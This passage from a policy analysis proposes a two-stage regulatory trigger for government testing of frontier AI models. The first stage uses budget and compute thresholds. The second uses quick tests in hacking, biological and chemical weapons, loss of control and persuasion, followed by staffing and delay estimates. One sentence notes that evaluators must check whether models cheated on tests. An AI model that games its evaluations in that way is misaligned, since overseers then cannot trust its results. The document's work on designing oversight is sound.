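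- its developer spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research;
- it took more than 10^25 operations to train;
- it took more than 10^23 operations to train, mainly on biological sequences.

To avoid repeating work, the regulator could skip any version that scores within three index points of the last one it examined from the same developer, unless the developer has changed the model's danger rating. Counting from the last model examined prevents a developer from avoiding examination by splitting one big improvement into many small ones. Three points is about the size of the index's error, so some decisions would be wrong. The rule would still have selected Astra, which gained four points.

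Mythos Preview and Astra pass the first stage because of their developers' budgets, and Evo 2 passes because of the biological threshold. Kimi K3.1 Pro probably qualifies too, but officials would have to download it and test it without Moonshot's help.

In the second stage, every selected model gets quick tests in four domains: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and persuasion. Only the domains where the quick test raises concern get a thorough examination. For biology, this examination might be what the Frontier Model Forum calls a threat simulation, much like the 2025 novice trial.

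The staff time needed depends on assumptions, but METR's experience gives a starting point. Its time-horizon evaluation runs about 1,000 attempts per model, which could take a day if nothing went wrong. In practice it takes at least one to two weeks, because software breaks and people have to check whether the model cheated. This estimate therefore assumes that a quick test takes a team of four people two weeks, and that a thorough examination takes the same team eight weeks, as long as the laboratory sessions in the novice trial. If five companies each release a substantially new model every three months, 20 models a year pass the filter. The estimate also assumes that each team works 45 weeks a year and that a quarter of the quick tests raise concern.

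| Design | Quick tests | Thorough examinations | Team-weeks a year | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking only | 20 | 5 | 80 | 7 |
| Two stages, four domains | 80 | 20 | 320 | 28 |
| Thorough examination of everything | 0 | 80 | 640 | 57 |
| Two stages, if every quick test raises concern | 80 | 80 | 800 | 71 |

Testing four domains costs four times as much as testing one, but it still takes fewer than 30 people. The chemical weapons inspectorate employs about 500. The full cost would be higher, since governments would also need managers, secure computers and offices, and biological design models would add some work. Hiring is probably a bigger obstacle than money, because the companies being examined will pay very well for anyone who can examine them.

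The last row is the most worrying, because quick tests save time only if they can show that some models are safe enough to skip thorough examination. The forum essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes developers and researchers building ever harder tests to show that models were below a dangerous level, and models then catching up with those too. On the assumptions above, quick tests are worth running only if they clear more than a quarter of cases. Below that, it would take fewer resources to examine everything thoroughly from the start.

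### Vagueness, over-coverage and delay

A two-stage design largely avoids the need to define general capability, which critics of broad triggers often say nobody can do. A company can check whether it meets the first stage by reading its own accounts and counting its own operations. The current secret arrangement is vaguer. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, complained in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". With a public first stage, companies would at least know whether the rules apply to them. The second stage would still involve judgment, particularly on loss of control, which has no agreed measure of danger.

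A stronger objection is that any fixed compute threshold will cover too many companies as computing gets cheaper. Critics of SB 1047 raised this in 2024, and legislators responded by requiring that the training run also cost more than $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that covering ever more companies would waste the time of regulators who have little expertise to spare. The 10^25 threshold is the most vulnerable to this problem. A regulator could drop it and keep the budget test, but would then miss a new company that spends little.

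How much over-coverage matters also depends on what the trigger requires. A mistake can keep a harmless product off the market if the company needs a license, but is a tolerable inconvenience if the company only has to run two weeks of tests. Ziosi and colleagues describe the general dilemma that acting too early can entrench rules that don't work, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. A trigger that leads only to testing is a fairly low-burden way to act early, since the results also help officials decide whether they need stricter rules.

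In theory, the two-stage design performs best on delay. With a separate team for each domain, the quick tests would take two weeks, which fits within the June order's 30 days, but an eight-week examination would exceed that limit. However, spending and planned compute are known months before release, so examiners could prepare their tests while the model was still in training and try them on early versions. A hacking threshold doesn't provide this advance notice, because nobody can measure how well a model hacks until it has been built.

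Early versions are an imperfect guide because a model's abilities can change a great deal in the final months of training. Examiners would have to repeat some tests on the finished model, and a serious finding in the last week would still force a choice between delaying the launch and releasing the model with tighter restrictions. Sacks and the companies accepted 30 days only after rejecting 90, so they would probably resist any design that could hold up a release for longer. Officials could offer to let the launch go ahead on time unless a quick test raised concern. Under the table's assumptions, and if results in the four domains are independent, about a third of models would pass all four tests and launch without further examination.
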